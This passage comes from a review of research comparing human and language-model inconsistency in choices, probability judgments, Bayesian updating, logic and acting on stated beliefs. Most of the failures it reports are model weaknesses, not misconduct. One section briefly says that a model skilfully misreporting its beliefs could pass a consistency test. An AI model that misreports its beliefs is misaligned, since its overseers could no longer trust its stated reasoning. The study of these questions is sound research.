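| Indifferent | Chooses by position | Chooses each half the time |

Suppose a model with a fragile preference gives one CV a value of 5 and a better one 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, it always picks the first CV, even when that is the weaker one (5.2 against 5.1), so it appears indifferent between the two. Temperature 1 works roughly like adding a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first CV's value. The better CV then wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second. Its average of 62.5% over both orders reveals the preference.

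Yin and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between CVs and between paint colors for a child's room. The colors came in four levels of quality, with two similar colors compared at each level. At temperature zero, every model chose the same position at least 98% of the time at each level. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and level showed a significant preference for one of the colors. In those eight, the color chosen less often at temperature 1 was almost always chosen at temperature zero when it was in the favored position. In one pair of CVs, one CV was 1.5 times as likely to be chosen as the other at temperature 1, even though order could decide the choice between them at temperature zero.

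"Worse" here means worse by the model's own choices at temperature 1, and a human recruiter might disagree. Some of those choices may rest on irrelevant details. For example, Claude 3 Haiku picked a candidate named Christopher Taylor over one named Andrew Harris in 64% of 128 comparisons, though the names gave no evidence about ability. Yin and colleagues also selected pairs in which neither option consistently won, so order was unusually likely to determine the choice.

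The models tended to choose the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones. With three options, GPT-4o-mini sometimes preferred the middle one. Ana Valenzuela and Priya Raghubir found in 2009 that shoppers also favor the product in the center of a display, partly because they think shops put popular products there. Yin and colleagues mistakenly believed that nobody had documented a preference for the middle in people.

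*Fragile Preferences* included no human participants, but elections give some idea of how strongly order affects people, although the task is very different. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (1998) studied 118 races in Ohio and found that the order of names on the ballot affected the vote in about half of them. In those races, candidates gained an average of 2.5 percentage points from being listed first. The three models relied on position far more than voters did. But all three were small, and Moore and colleagues found order effects in most of their smaller models and not in the larger ones, so the result may not extend even to the best models of 2024.

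### Decoys and comparisons in models

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for four effects of adding another option. Suppose a buyer is choosing between a cheap car that uses a lot of fuel and an expensive car that uses little:

- Attraction: adding a car that costs slightly more than the cheap one and uses more fuel makes the cheap car more popular. This is the usual decoy effect.
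- Repulsion: adding such an inferior car makes the cheap car less popular, perhaps because it now looks like one of a bad lot.
- Similarity: adding another cheap, thirsty car of about the same quality takes buyers mainly from the cheap car, which helps the expensive one.
- Compromise: adding a car that is even cheaper and even thirstier turns the original cheap car into the middle choice and makes it more popular.

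The GPT models showed all four. They could show both attraction and repulsion because the effect of an extra option depends on how it compares with the others. The pattern differed somewhat from the human one, but the result doesn't establish that either people or models were affected more. People and models share these effects, but not the sensitivity to "Case 1" and "(A)".

A choice can also depend on options that are no longer available. In an experiment by William Hayes and Douglas Wedell (2023), people learned by trial and error which option paid more in each of several pairs. When they then chose between options from different pairs, they often preferred one that had been the better of its pair to one that paid more but had been the worse of its pair.

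Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*, gave models a shorter version with slot machines. The models chose between a machine that paid about $18 and had been the better of its pair, and one that paid about $21 but had been the worse of its pair. GPT-4 Turbo chose the $21 machine in only 17% of runs, even though its prompt listed all the earlier payouts. When the prompt first asked it to estimate each machine's payout in dollars, it chose correctly in 97% of runs. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students likewise valued bets differently when they had to name a price.

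People's bias was probably larger in one respect, because they sometimes preferred an option that paid $15 less on average, whereas GPT-4 Turbo mostly went wrong when the machines differed by $3. Estimating payouts also helped the models more than it helped people. However, the payouts were less variable in the models' version, and people had to remember them. The wording of the record also mattered. When it stated how much more or less each machine had paid than its partner, Llama-2-70B chose a $33 machine over an $18 one in only 6 of 30 runs. Both models date from 2023.

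### Defaults, suggestions and highlighting

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any choice, such as ticking a box in advance. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) compared 14 models with people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table shows how many points each type of prize is worth but hides how many of each type a basket contains. Players lose points for each number they reveal, so a good player reveals only a few before choosing.

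In one version, the game offered a default basket that the player could accept. People chose this basket 51% of the time when it wasn't marked as the default and 88% of the time when it was. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini chose the default every time. In another version, the game suggested a random basket before the player had chosen. People took the suggestion 35% of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often. When the random suggestion came after the player's first choice, people took it 25% of the time. Many models still took it more often, but o3 Mini took it only 7% of the time.

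The game could also make one row of the table cheaper to reveal. When the cheaper row wasn't the most useful one, people still started there 57% of the time, and most of the models did so between 83% and 100% of the time.

Following these cues was sometimes reasonable, so not all of this is inconsistency. The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually sensible, and people earned 175 points with a default and 161 without one. Making a row cheaper gives the player a real reason to look there, beyond the change in its appearance. Even a random suggestion revealed one high number for free. Models that followed every cue may have given too much weight to a little evidence rather than reacted to something irrelevant. The results with random suggestions are better evidence of a problem, because most models earned less than people in that condition.

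At their usual settings, three of the strongest models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people in their response to defaults, suggestions or highlighting. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on the first two but still followed unhelpful highlighting too often. An earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), tested eight older models and found all of them oversensitive in some way. The headline of a press report on the later study, *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026), fits most of the 14 models but not the best ones.

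The improvement depends on how much a model reasons before it acts. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 chose the default 99% of the time and took early suggestions 64% of the time. With medium reasoning, it chose the default less often than people did. When the task included a default option, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning cost roughly 100 times as much. A company that runs GPT-5 as cheaply as possible would therefore get a model that is easier to nudge than a person, although the same model can match people when it reasons more.

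## Do people's and models' beliefs fit together?

Someone buys two tickets, paying $0.60 for one worth $1 if it rains tomorrow and $0.55 for one worth $1 if it doesn't. She has paid $1.15 for a certain $1. If these prices reflect how likely she thinks each outcome is, her probabilities add up to 115%, which is incoherent.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) explain in *From Prompts to Posteriors* that someone's probabilities allow a Dutch book exactly when they break one of the basic rules of probability. Researchers can therefore test whether beliefs are coherent without knowing how the events turn out or asking anyone to place a bet. The test doesn't show whether people and models would bet as their stated beliefs imply.

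People break these rules often. Some recent models break them much less within a single conversation, but frequently do so across separate ones.

### The probability of two things at once

In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. Judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

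Some students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer coherent. But *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) points out that people also make the error in versions of the question that try to rule out such readings.

They compared GPT-5 with 553 Americans who had answered 78 questions for an earlier study, shortly before the 2020 presidential election. The questions were about how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win certain states, alone or in combination. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state.

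Suppose a man gives Biden a 60% chance of winning Michigan and a 40% chance of winning Ohio. If he then gives Biden a 50% chance of winning both, he has rated winning both as more likely than winning Ohio, which is impossible. If he says 70%, he has rated winning both as more likely than winning either state. People can make the opposite mistake with "or" by rating a win in Michigan or Ohio as less likely than a win in Michigan.

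| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above at least one of the two | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "A and B" rated above both | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| "A or B" rated below at least one of the two | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| "A or B" rated below both | 22.9% | 0.1% |
| Average distance from 100% when adding Biden's and Trump's chances in a state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

Imannezhad and colleagues tried to test GPT-5 and people under similar conditions. They gave GPT-5 the same instructions as the people, which asked for first impressions, and let it see only its role and its seven latest questions and answers. However, GPT-5 ran at its default setting, which let it reason before each answer, so it may have done much more thinking than the people did.

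The election result could also have been in GPT-5's training data, although the instructions were to answer as if the result were unknown. A respondent who knows the result can easily give coherent answers by assigning every outcome a probability close to 0 or 100%. But on average GPT-5 gave Trump a better chance than Biden of winning Georgia, which Biden won, so it was not simply reporting the result.

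The errors also followed different patterns in people and in GPT-5. GPT-5 runs with more "and" errors nearly always had more "or" errors too (a correlation of 0.97), while in people the two were almost unrelated (0.03). Psychologists disagree about what causes the human errors. One proposal is that people estimate probabilities from small samples of memories.

### Do people believe contradictory conspiracy theories?

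Michael Wood, Karen Douglas and Robbie Sutton reported in 2012 that the more people agreed that Princess Diana had faked her own death, the more they agreed that someone had murdered her. This correlation doesn't show that conspiracy theorists believe both, although many writers took it that way. Suppose people rate their agreement from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, and half of a group answers 1 to both statements while the other half answers 3 to both. The correlation is 1, even though everyone rejects both theories.

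Jan-Willem van Prooijen and colleagues asked participants whether they believed the official account, so that they could calculate the correlation between beliefs in incompatible conspiracy theories separately for believers and doubters (described in Bellingtier, 2023, *Social Psychology*). The positive correlation came mostly from people who rejected both theories. On average, fewer than 3% of participants endorsed two incompatible ones.

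People are more willing to endorse two theories that could both be true. Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019) surveyed 252 students in Serbia for *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?* and found that 42% gave answers about the origin of HIV that looked incompatible. For example, some agreed both that Americans had made the virus deliberately and that Europeans had. Agreement with one of these claims correlated with agreement with the other at 0.58, but the claims don't strictly conflict, since laboratories could have worked together.

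Only 9% agreed both that the secret service had killed the paramilitary leader Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, and that he had faked his death. Agreement with one claim was negatively correlated with agreement with the other (−0.27). 2% agreed with both of the same claims about Slobodan Milošević, the former Serbian president.

Lukić and colleagues also interviewed 26 of the students who had endorsed clashing theories. Some cared about a claim's main point and ignored the details that clashed. Others treated both theories as possible, but the survey had no middle option, so these students had to agree or disagree with each.

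A later paper defends the original claim, with a better measure. Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Still very much dead and alive*, convert each level of agreement into a probability. Two theories that can't both be true should have probabilities that add up to no more than 1. If they add up to more, the incoherence score is

I = (P(A) + P(B) − 1) / √2

Someone who gives the faked death a probability of 0.9 and the murder 0.4 scores 0.21. The maximum is 0.71, for certainty in both. Unlike a correlation, this score measures each person's incoherence, and it is zero for people who reject both theories.

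Miani and colleagues applied the score to eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants. Incoherence rose with belief in conspiracy theories in general, and the strongest believers had a 91% probability of being incoherent. This is compatible with van Prooijen's 3%, which is the share of all participants, few of whom were strong believers, who endorsed both theories. Miani and colleagues counted people as incoherent if their total was even slightly above 1.

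The result also depends on treating agreement as probability. If the seven points of a scale are spread evenly from 0 to 1, "slightly agree" becomes 0.67, and a person who gives that answer to both stories counts as incoherent because the probabilities add up to more than 1. Some of the students in Serbia might have meant only that both stories were plausible. Miani and colleagues partly answer this objection with a second experiment, in which 469 people stated probabilities directly for explanations of invented events. Incoherence was again correlated with belief in conspiracy theories.

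That experiment suggested two sources of incoherence. One was paying too little attention to logic, which showed in people's responses to pairs of statements where exactly one must be true, such as "she is dead" and "she is not dead". The other was a conspiratorial worldview, which led people to accept rival conspiracy theories because both fit it. So some people do hold conflicting conspiracy beliefs, but the 2012 correlation was poor evidence of this.

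### Noticing a clash

People can miss an inconsistency even when asked to look for one. Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues (2000) gave people problems like this one. Only one of two statements about a tray is true: either "it is heavy or elegant, or both", or "it is elegant and portable". Could the tray be elegant and portable? Many people wrongly say yes. An elegant and portable tray would make both statements true, and only one can be. People tend to imagine the case in which the second statement is true and forget to check the first.

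People's everyday beliefs can also contradict each other without anyone noticing. In *Do Whales Have Hair?* (2025), Sommer and Lombrozo asked 500 Americans sets of three related questions. One set asked whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair. Answering no to the first and yes to the other two is inconsistent. In this order, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% when the order was reversed so that the general facts came first.

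Sommer and Lombrozo then showed people all three questions with their answers and let them make changes. The odds of someone revising an answer were about seven times as high if the answers were inconsistent. This suggests that people care about consistency but don't compare beliefs they aren't thinking about at the same time. They could hardly compare everything they believe, because the number of possible combinations is enormous.

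Inconsistent answers don't always mean inconsistent beliefs. Someone may say that all ducks lay eggs, meaning every species of duck, and then say that male ducks don't. In a second experiment, Sommer and Lombrozo asked 274 people whether they blamed any inconsistency on their answers or on their reading of the questions. Only 8% of those who were inconsistent blamed their answers when the questions were ambiguous, like those about ducks, compared with 42% when the questions were more like those about whales.

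By a strict count, 8% of all participants gave inconsistent answers to the clearer questions, wanted to change them, and blamed their answers rather than the questions. The true rate could be higher, because people may prefer to blame the question.

Models also do better when related questions appear together. Filbry and colleagues took questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and built 30 sets of related questions around them. They checked three rules:

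- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.
- The probabilities of outcomes that cover every possibility without overlapping should add up to 100%.
- A score of at least 95% can't be more likely than a score of at least 90%.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the models broke almost every rule in more than half of the sets. When they asked the questions in the same chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of the sets and Gemma in only one of the 30.

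Even a small deviation from the rules allows a Dutch book, so these shares don't measure how much money the models would lose. A model that gives rain a 61% chance in one chat and no rain a 40% chance in another is barely incoherent, since the two add up to 101%. Random variation between separate chats would be enough to produce many such small errors.

The change from separate chats to one resembles the effect of question order on people. But a model in a new chat can't see its earlier answers, while Sommer and Lombrozo's participants could remember theirs and still missed some of the clashes.

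### Updating on evidence

Beliefs should also fit together as evidence arrives. Suppose a detective thinks the gardener and the cook are each 50% likely to have stolen a necklace. She then finds muddy footprints, and she thinks the chance of finding them is 80% if the gardener is the thief and 20% if the cook is. By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply each suspect's starting probability by the chance of the footprints if that suspect is the thief, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The gardener gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the cook 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the probability that the gardener did it is now 0.4/0.5 = 80%. If she says 60%, her new belief doesn't fit her others.

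Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) test models this way in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. The model gives its starting probabilities for several hypotheses and the likelihood of the evidence under each one. The researchers use Bayes' theorem to calculate the updated probabilities that follow from these numbers, then compare them with the probabilities the model gives after seeing the evidence. The comparison uses no outside facts, so a model can be completely wrong about footprints and still pass.

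They call the difference the information processing gap. The idea goes back to the economist Arnold Zellner, who compared the information that goes into an update with the information that comes out. As *Coherent Information Deletion* (2026) explains, he showed that Bayes' theorem is the only rule that neither loses information nor adds any that wasn't there. In Zellner's form, the gap is

gap = Σ q(h) × log( q(h) / b(h) )

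where q(h) is the stated probability of hypothesis h after the evidence, b(h) is the probability that Bayes' theorem gives, and Σ means adding up over all the hypotheses. The gap is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. For the detective, it is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.2), which is about 0.10.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways for models to take in evidence. Some produced updates very close to those given by Bayes' theorem, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often did better on the task the beliefs were needed for, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' underlying assumptions about the world are inaccurate. Likewise, if the cook also walks through the garden every day, the footprints are weaker evidence than the detective thinks. Her incoherent 60% may then be closer to the truth than the 80% that follows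 from her assumptions. If so, making her beliefs coherent by moving to 80% would make her judgment worse.

Filbry and colleagues ran a similar check using the game of twenty questions. A model asked yes/no questions to identify an animal, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave with those implied by its own judgment of each answer. Without reasoning, the two sets of probabilities diverged after a few questions for all five models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. On average, the models ended up giving the right animal a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian player did. When three of the models could reason first, the gap shrank considerably, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

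It is less clear whether size alone helps. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently. But Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, found that size alone didn't keep a model's beliefs consistent as a conversation grew longer. They used multiple-choice questions in which every option was correct, so that a model's knowledge couldn't affect the result. Extra training on code and mathematics did help, but it also led to more logical failures.

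None of these experiments included people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compares two models, one of them GPT-4o, with 2019 data on people's judgments of whether a man or a woman was a doctor or a nurse. The models and the people all came close to following Bayes' theorem. However, the order of the questions affected the models more, and GPT-4o's final estimates tended to be lower than its other answers implied. So models aren't more consistent than people in every test of this kind, though GPT-4o was an old model by 2026.

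### Logic and believable conclusions

Logic also requires answers to fit together. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. "Everything with wings can fly; penguins have wings; so penguins can fly" is valid, even though its conclusion is false. "All birds lay eggs; penguins lay eggs; so penguins are birds" is invalid despite its true conclusion, because the same reasoning would make a crocodile a bird.

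Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) asked people to judge arguments like these by logic alone. Across their three experiments, people accepted the following shares:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Validity affected which arguments people accepted, but they accepted more invalid arguments with believable conclusions than valid ones with unbelievable conclusions. This tendency, called belief bias, can be sensible in ordinary life, since a false conclusion is a good reason to doubt a premise. But here the participants were told to assume that the premises were true, so whether they believed the conclusion was irrelevant.

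In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that both people and models, including PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, were more likely to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. The models also tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer.

People and models can have similar biases but differ in accuracy. Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues (2024) compared people with several sizes of PaLM 2 on syllogisms, which are two-premise arguments of this kind. The larger models were more logical than both the smaller ones and people, but they still made some typically human mistakes. Marco Valentino and colleagues (2025) also found that believable content misled several smaller open models. These results don't show how much belief bias remains in models that reason at length before answering, and such reasoning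 made a large difference in Filbry and colleagues' tests.

### Circular preferences

Preferences can be incoherent in much the same way as probabilities. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. He would pay a little to swap his tea for juice, the juice for coffee, and the coffee for tea. He would then have the drink he started with and less money. Preferences that form a circle like this are called intransitive.

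In 1969, Tversky found that some students' preferences among gambles were circular. The first gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00. Each gamble after that had a prize 25 cents smaller and a chance of winning 1 in 24 greater, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky showed the chances as slices of a wheel, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win, and some students kept choosing the larger prize. But when they compared the first gamble with the last, the difference in chances was obvious, and they chose the last.

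This doesn't show how common circular preferences are, because Tversky selected eight students from 18 after a preliminary session in which they had tended to choose that way. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011) also argued that people can appear to have circular preferences without ever having them. Imagine a woman whose tastes vary from day to day:

- On a third of days, she prefers soup to pasta and pasta to curry.
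- On another third, she prefers pasta to curry and curry to soup.
- On the rest, she prefers curry to soup and soup to pasta.

Suppose a person chooses soup over pasta on two-thirds of days, pasta over curry on two-thirds of days, and curry over soup on two-thirds of days. Her usual choices form a cycle, even though she ranks the three dishes in a consistent order each day.

Regenwetter and colleagues' test follows from this. If her preferences are never circular, at most two of those three choices can hold on any day, so their frequencies can't add up to more than 2. Hers add up to exactly 2, while those of a person who made each choice 90% of the time would add up to 2.7. Data from experiments like Tversky's almost always stayed within such limits.

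Birnbaum objected that the test treats repeated choices as independent, even though people may remember what they chose before. But his own experiments also found few people with lasting circular preferences. So most of the apparent circles are better evidence that people's preferences vary than that they are incoherent at any one time.

Large models also show few circles. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The probability that three outcomes formed a circle fell as models grew, and was below 1% in the largest. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. This cancels out order effects, so it removes some of the inconsistency a user would see.

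### Spending a budget consistently

Economists also test whether someone's purchases could all come from a single set of preferences. Suppose a shopper has $10 to spend each day. On Monday, meat costs $1 a portion and tomatoes cost $2, and she buys two portions of meat and four of tomatoes. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four of meat and two of tomatoes. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $8 but chose to spend $10 on a different one, so no fixed preferences can explain both choices.

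The consistency score, known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how serious such conflicts are. It is the largest share of the budget at which the conflicts disappear. If the shopper had only $8 a day, her choices would no longer conflict, so she scores 0.8. A score of 1 means there was no conflict.

In *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT*, Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu, You Shan and Songfa Zhong (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and people 25 such decisions in each of four areas. They had to split money between two risky investments, between now and later, and between themselves and another person, and a food budget between meat and tomatoes. GPT-3.5 scored close to 1 in every area, higher than the people did. Changing the temperature or asking it to answer as someone of a particular age or gender made little difference.

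A high score doesn't require much thought about what one wants. A shopper who always spends everything on meat scores a perfect 1, and so does one who always spends half her money on each food. GPT-3.5's choices also varied less from run to run than people's did from person to person, as one would expect if it was following a simple rule. Its scores fell when the researchers stated the prices differently or had it choose from a list of baskets instead of dividing the budget freely.

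## Do people and models act on the beliefs they state?

A person's beliefs can be consistent with each other and still have little effect on what she does. For example, she might say that there is an 80% chance of rain and that she hates getting wet, then choose to leave her umbrella at home.

People's specific attitudes predict their behavior fairly well, but their general attitudes are a poor guide to any single action. Models from 2024 and 2025 often bet against their own stated probabilities. The strongest models in a 2026 study mostly made the decisions their probabilities implied, but that study used different tasks and a more lenient standard.

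### What people say and what they do

In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They stopped at 251 hotels, restaurants and similar businesses, and only one turned them away. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to ask the businesses whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

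This result, published in 1934, is less of a contradiction than it looks. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple. The letter also asked about "members of the Chinese race", and a hotel owner may have pictured someone quite different from two polite, well-dressed guests with a white companion. Refusing people is also easier in a letter than at the front desk.

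Allan Wicker (1969) reviewed dozens of studies that had measured attitudes and behavior in the same people. The correlation was rarely above 0.30 and often close to zero, so he doubted that people have stable attitudes that guide what they do. Stephen Kraus (1995) later found a higher average correlation, 0.38, across 88 studies. David Wallace and colleagues (2005) reviewed 797 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.41 for behavior of average difficulty under average social pressure. If half of a group favors giving blood and half of the group gives it, a correlation of 0.4 means that about 70% of those in favor give blood, and so do about 30% of the rest.

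The correlation between people's attitudes and their behavior depends heavily on what researchers ask. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard (1979) asked women about their attitudes and found out two years later whether they had used the contraceptive pill.

| Attitude towards | Correlation with using the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
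| Using birth control pills during the next two years | 0.57 |

A woman can approve of birth control but not take the pill, because she wants a baby or prefers another method. Her general attitude is only one of many things that affect her decision. When she is asked about using the pill herself in the next two years, she takes most of the others into account in her answer.

General attitudes predict a combined set of acts better than they predict a single act. Russell Weigel and Lee Newman (1976) measured people's concern for the environment and then gave them 14 chances to act on it, such as signing petitions and recycling. Concern had an average correlation of 0.29 with a single act and a correlation of 0.62 with all the acts combined. As with political opinions, averaging removes much of the apparent inconsistency.

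A low correlation between attitudes and acts is weak evidence that people contradict themselves. Experiments with games give a stricter test. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three options per player and asked them how likely their opponent was to choose each one. The researchers used these answers to calculate which option had the highest expected payoff for the player. Players chose that option in only slightly more than half of the games, compared with the third expected from random choice. Yaw Nyarko and Andrew Schotter (2002) found that people did so about three-quarters of the time in a simpler two-option game that they played many times.

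### Models that bet against themselves

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models update their beliefs correctly, bet in line with them, and defend answers more firmly when they are more confident. A later revision, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, replaced the first test with one on using a search tool. The seven models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B.

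The updating test compared the probability a model gave after seeing new evidence with the correct update of its earlier probability. For some models, the average gap was as large as 30%. An agent that updates this badly will make poor decisions even if it acts on its latest belief.

The betting test used 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model first gave its own probability. In a separate conversation, it received the market's probability and $100 to bet with. Suppose the model thinks an event has a 60% chance and the market says 40%. If it wants the highest average payoff, it should bet everything on yes. If it is more cautious and wants its money to grow as fast as possible over many bets, it should follow the Kelly criterion:

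share of money to bet on yes = (own probability − market probability) / (1 − market probability)

Here that gives 0.2/0.6, or a third of its money. The two goals require bets of different sizes, but both bets are on yes.

Six of the seven models always chose the right side when betting on a fair coin that the market had mispriced, so they understood the task. On the real questions, no model bet in line with its own probability more than 79% of the time, under either goal and however the researchers measured its belief. In many of these conditions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini bet against their own beliefs more than half the time. Each model's bets under the two goals nearly always went in the same direction, so the mismatches were not just random errors.

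The market price may have given the models a reason to change their beliefs between the two conversations, since it sums up many people's forecasts. But it should move a model's belief towards the price, not past it. A model that starts at 70% and sees a price of 45% might settle on 55%, and it should still bet on yes. The price can therefore explain small bets better than bets on the wrong side, unless the model's belief was already close to the price. The prompt also told the models that the market might be wrong.

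Another objection concerns how Pal and colleagues measured belief. In one method, they had the model answer with a single letter, T or F, and read off the probability of each. These probabilities were poorly calibrated, differing from the model's actual rate of correct answers by about 43 percentage points on average, compared with 13 for probabilities that the model wrote out as numbers. A bet that conflicts with the letter probabilities may therefore not conflict with anything the model would say. However, the models also bet against the probabilities they had written out.

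In the third test, the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it kept the answer. A model may be stubborn or compliant in general, but it should not give up confident answers more often than doubtful ones. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* calls a model that meets this standard "belief-consistent". The score is the rank correlation between the model's confidence in its answers and how often it keeps them, so a model scores 1 if it always defends its more confident answers more often.

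Most models scored moderately well on consistency, but the most accurate model was not the most consistent. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 77% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 64%. For initially correct answers, GPT-4o's consistency score was 0.77 and Gemini's was 0.55. For initially wrong answers, GPT-4o's was 0.75 and Gemini's was −0.06, so Gemini's confidence had almost no bearing on which wrong answers it defended. That last score is shaky because it rests on few mistakes. On the coding questions, for example, Gemini made only about 57, which the researchers divided into ten groups by confidence, leaving about six in each.

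In the search test, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Most models searched more often when they were less confident, but for some, including Mistral Small when it stated its confidence in words, there was almost no connection between confidence and searching.

Better-calibrated models were only slightly more likely to act on their confidence, with a correlation of 0.17 across all the tests. Asking for a confidence figure along with the answer raised the open models' scores for defending answers by 0.19 when the researchers measured confidence by repeated sampling, but by only 0.01 when they used the probability of a single letter.

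### Knowing when not to answer

Models can also fail to act on doubts about their own answers. Suppose a quiz gives one point for a right answer, deducts four for a wrong one, and gives nothing for a blank. Answering raises your expected score only if you are more than 80% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence often helped predict whether they were right, yet they kept answering when the penalty for mistakes was high. They would have lost less if someone else had used their stated confidence to decide which questions to leave blank.

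Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a closer link between confidence and action. Four models that don't reason before answering each gave an answer and a confidence figure, then decided whether to commit to the answer or withhold it. The confidence figure was a better predictor of whether the model would commit to the answer than of whether the answer was right.

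These results are compatible. A model might withhold only the answers it is least sure of, whatever the penalty for a mistake. Its confidence would then predict which answers it withholds, but it would still answer far too often when the penalty is high.

### What a stated probability leaves out

Pal and colleagues told the models what goal to pursue. A model's goal is usually unknown, and the same belief can justify different actions under different goals. Two doctors may both think a patient has a 30% chance of being ill but treat him differently, because one fears missing an illness and the other fears needless treatment. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two conditions that should hold whatever the model's goal, provided that the goal is fixed and the model chooses at least roughly in line with it.

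The first is that the stated probability should include all the information about the disease that influences the decision. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them. If the model used no other information about the disease to choose those 40, it should be equally common among them and the other 60. If 20 of the 40 have it but only 10 of the 60, the model's decisions reflect information that its stated probability left out.

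The second condition is that decisions should shift in one direction as the stated probability rises, for example from "no disease" through "can't say" to "disease". These two conditions are all that anyone can test using only stated probabilities and decisions, without making assumptions about the model's preferences. Passing both would not prove that the stated probabilities are the model's actual beliefs, because a model that misreported its beliefs skillfully enough could also pass.

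Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four tasks, which covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. They ran GPT-5 with both minimal and high reasoning, so there were 16 combinations of model setting and task. Each model gave its probabilities and its decisions in separate conversations.

All 16 combinations failed the first condition, but most failures were small. When the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability, adding the model's decision reduced the error by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the others. On the second condition, decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations, and six were compatible with either a shift or no change. Only Llama's decisions on fever clearly shifted in the wrong direction.

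A model can fail the first condition either because its stated number is imprecise or because it is withholding information. If a model rounds its estimates for two patients, 27% and 33%, to 30%, it may diagnose only the second patient. Its decisions will then contain information that the rounded number lacks. People also round this way when they say "about 30%".

The same models did worse when checked for whether their probabilities were consistent with each other. A patient's chance of having a disease should equal the average of the chances given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models' answers broke this rule considerably more than the predictions of an ordinary statistical program, and no model was consistently the best. So a model can act on its stated probabilities fairly well even when those probabilities contradict each other.

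### One belief behind sixteen answers

If single answers are imprecise, it makes sense to infer a model's belief from many of them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) does this for nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. Wilder also worked on the study by Yamin and colleagues.

The models judged 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on real survey records;
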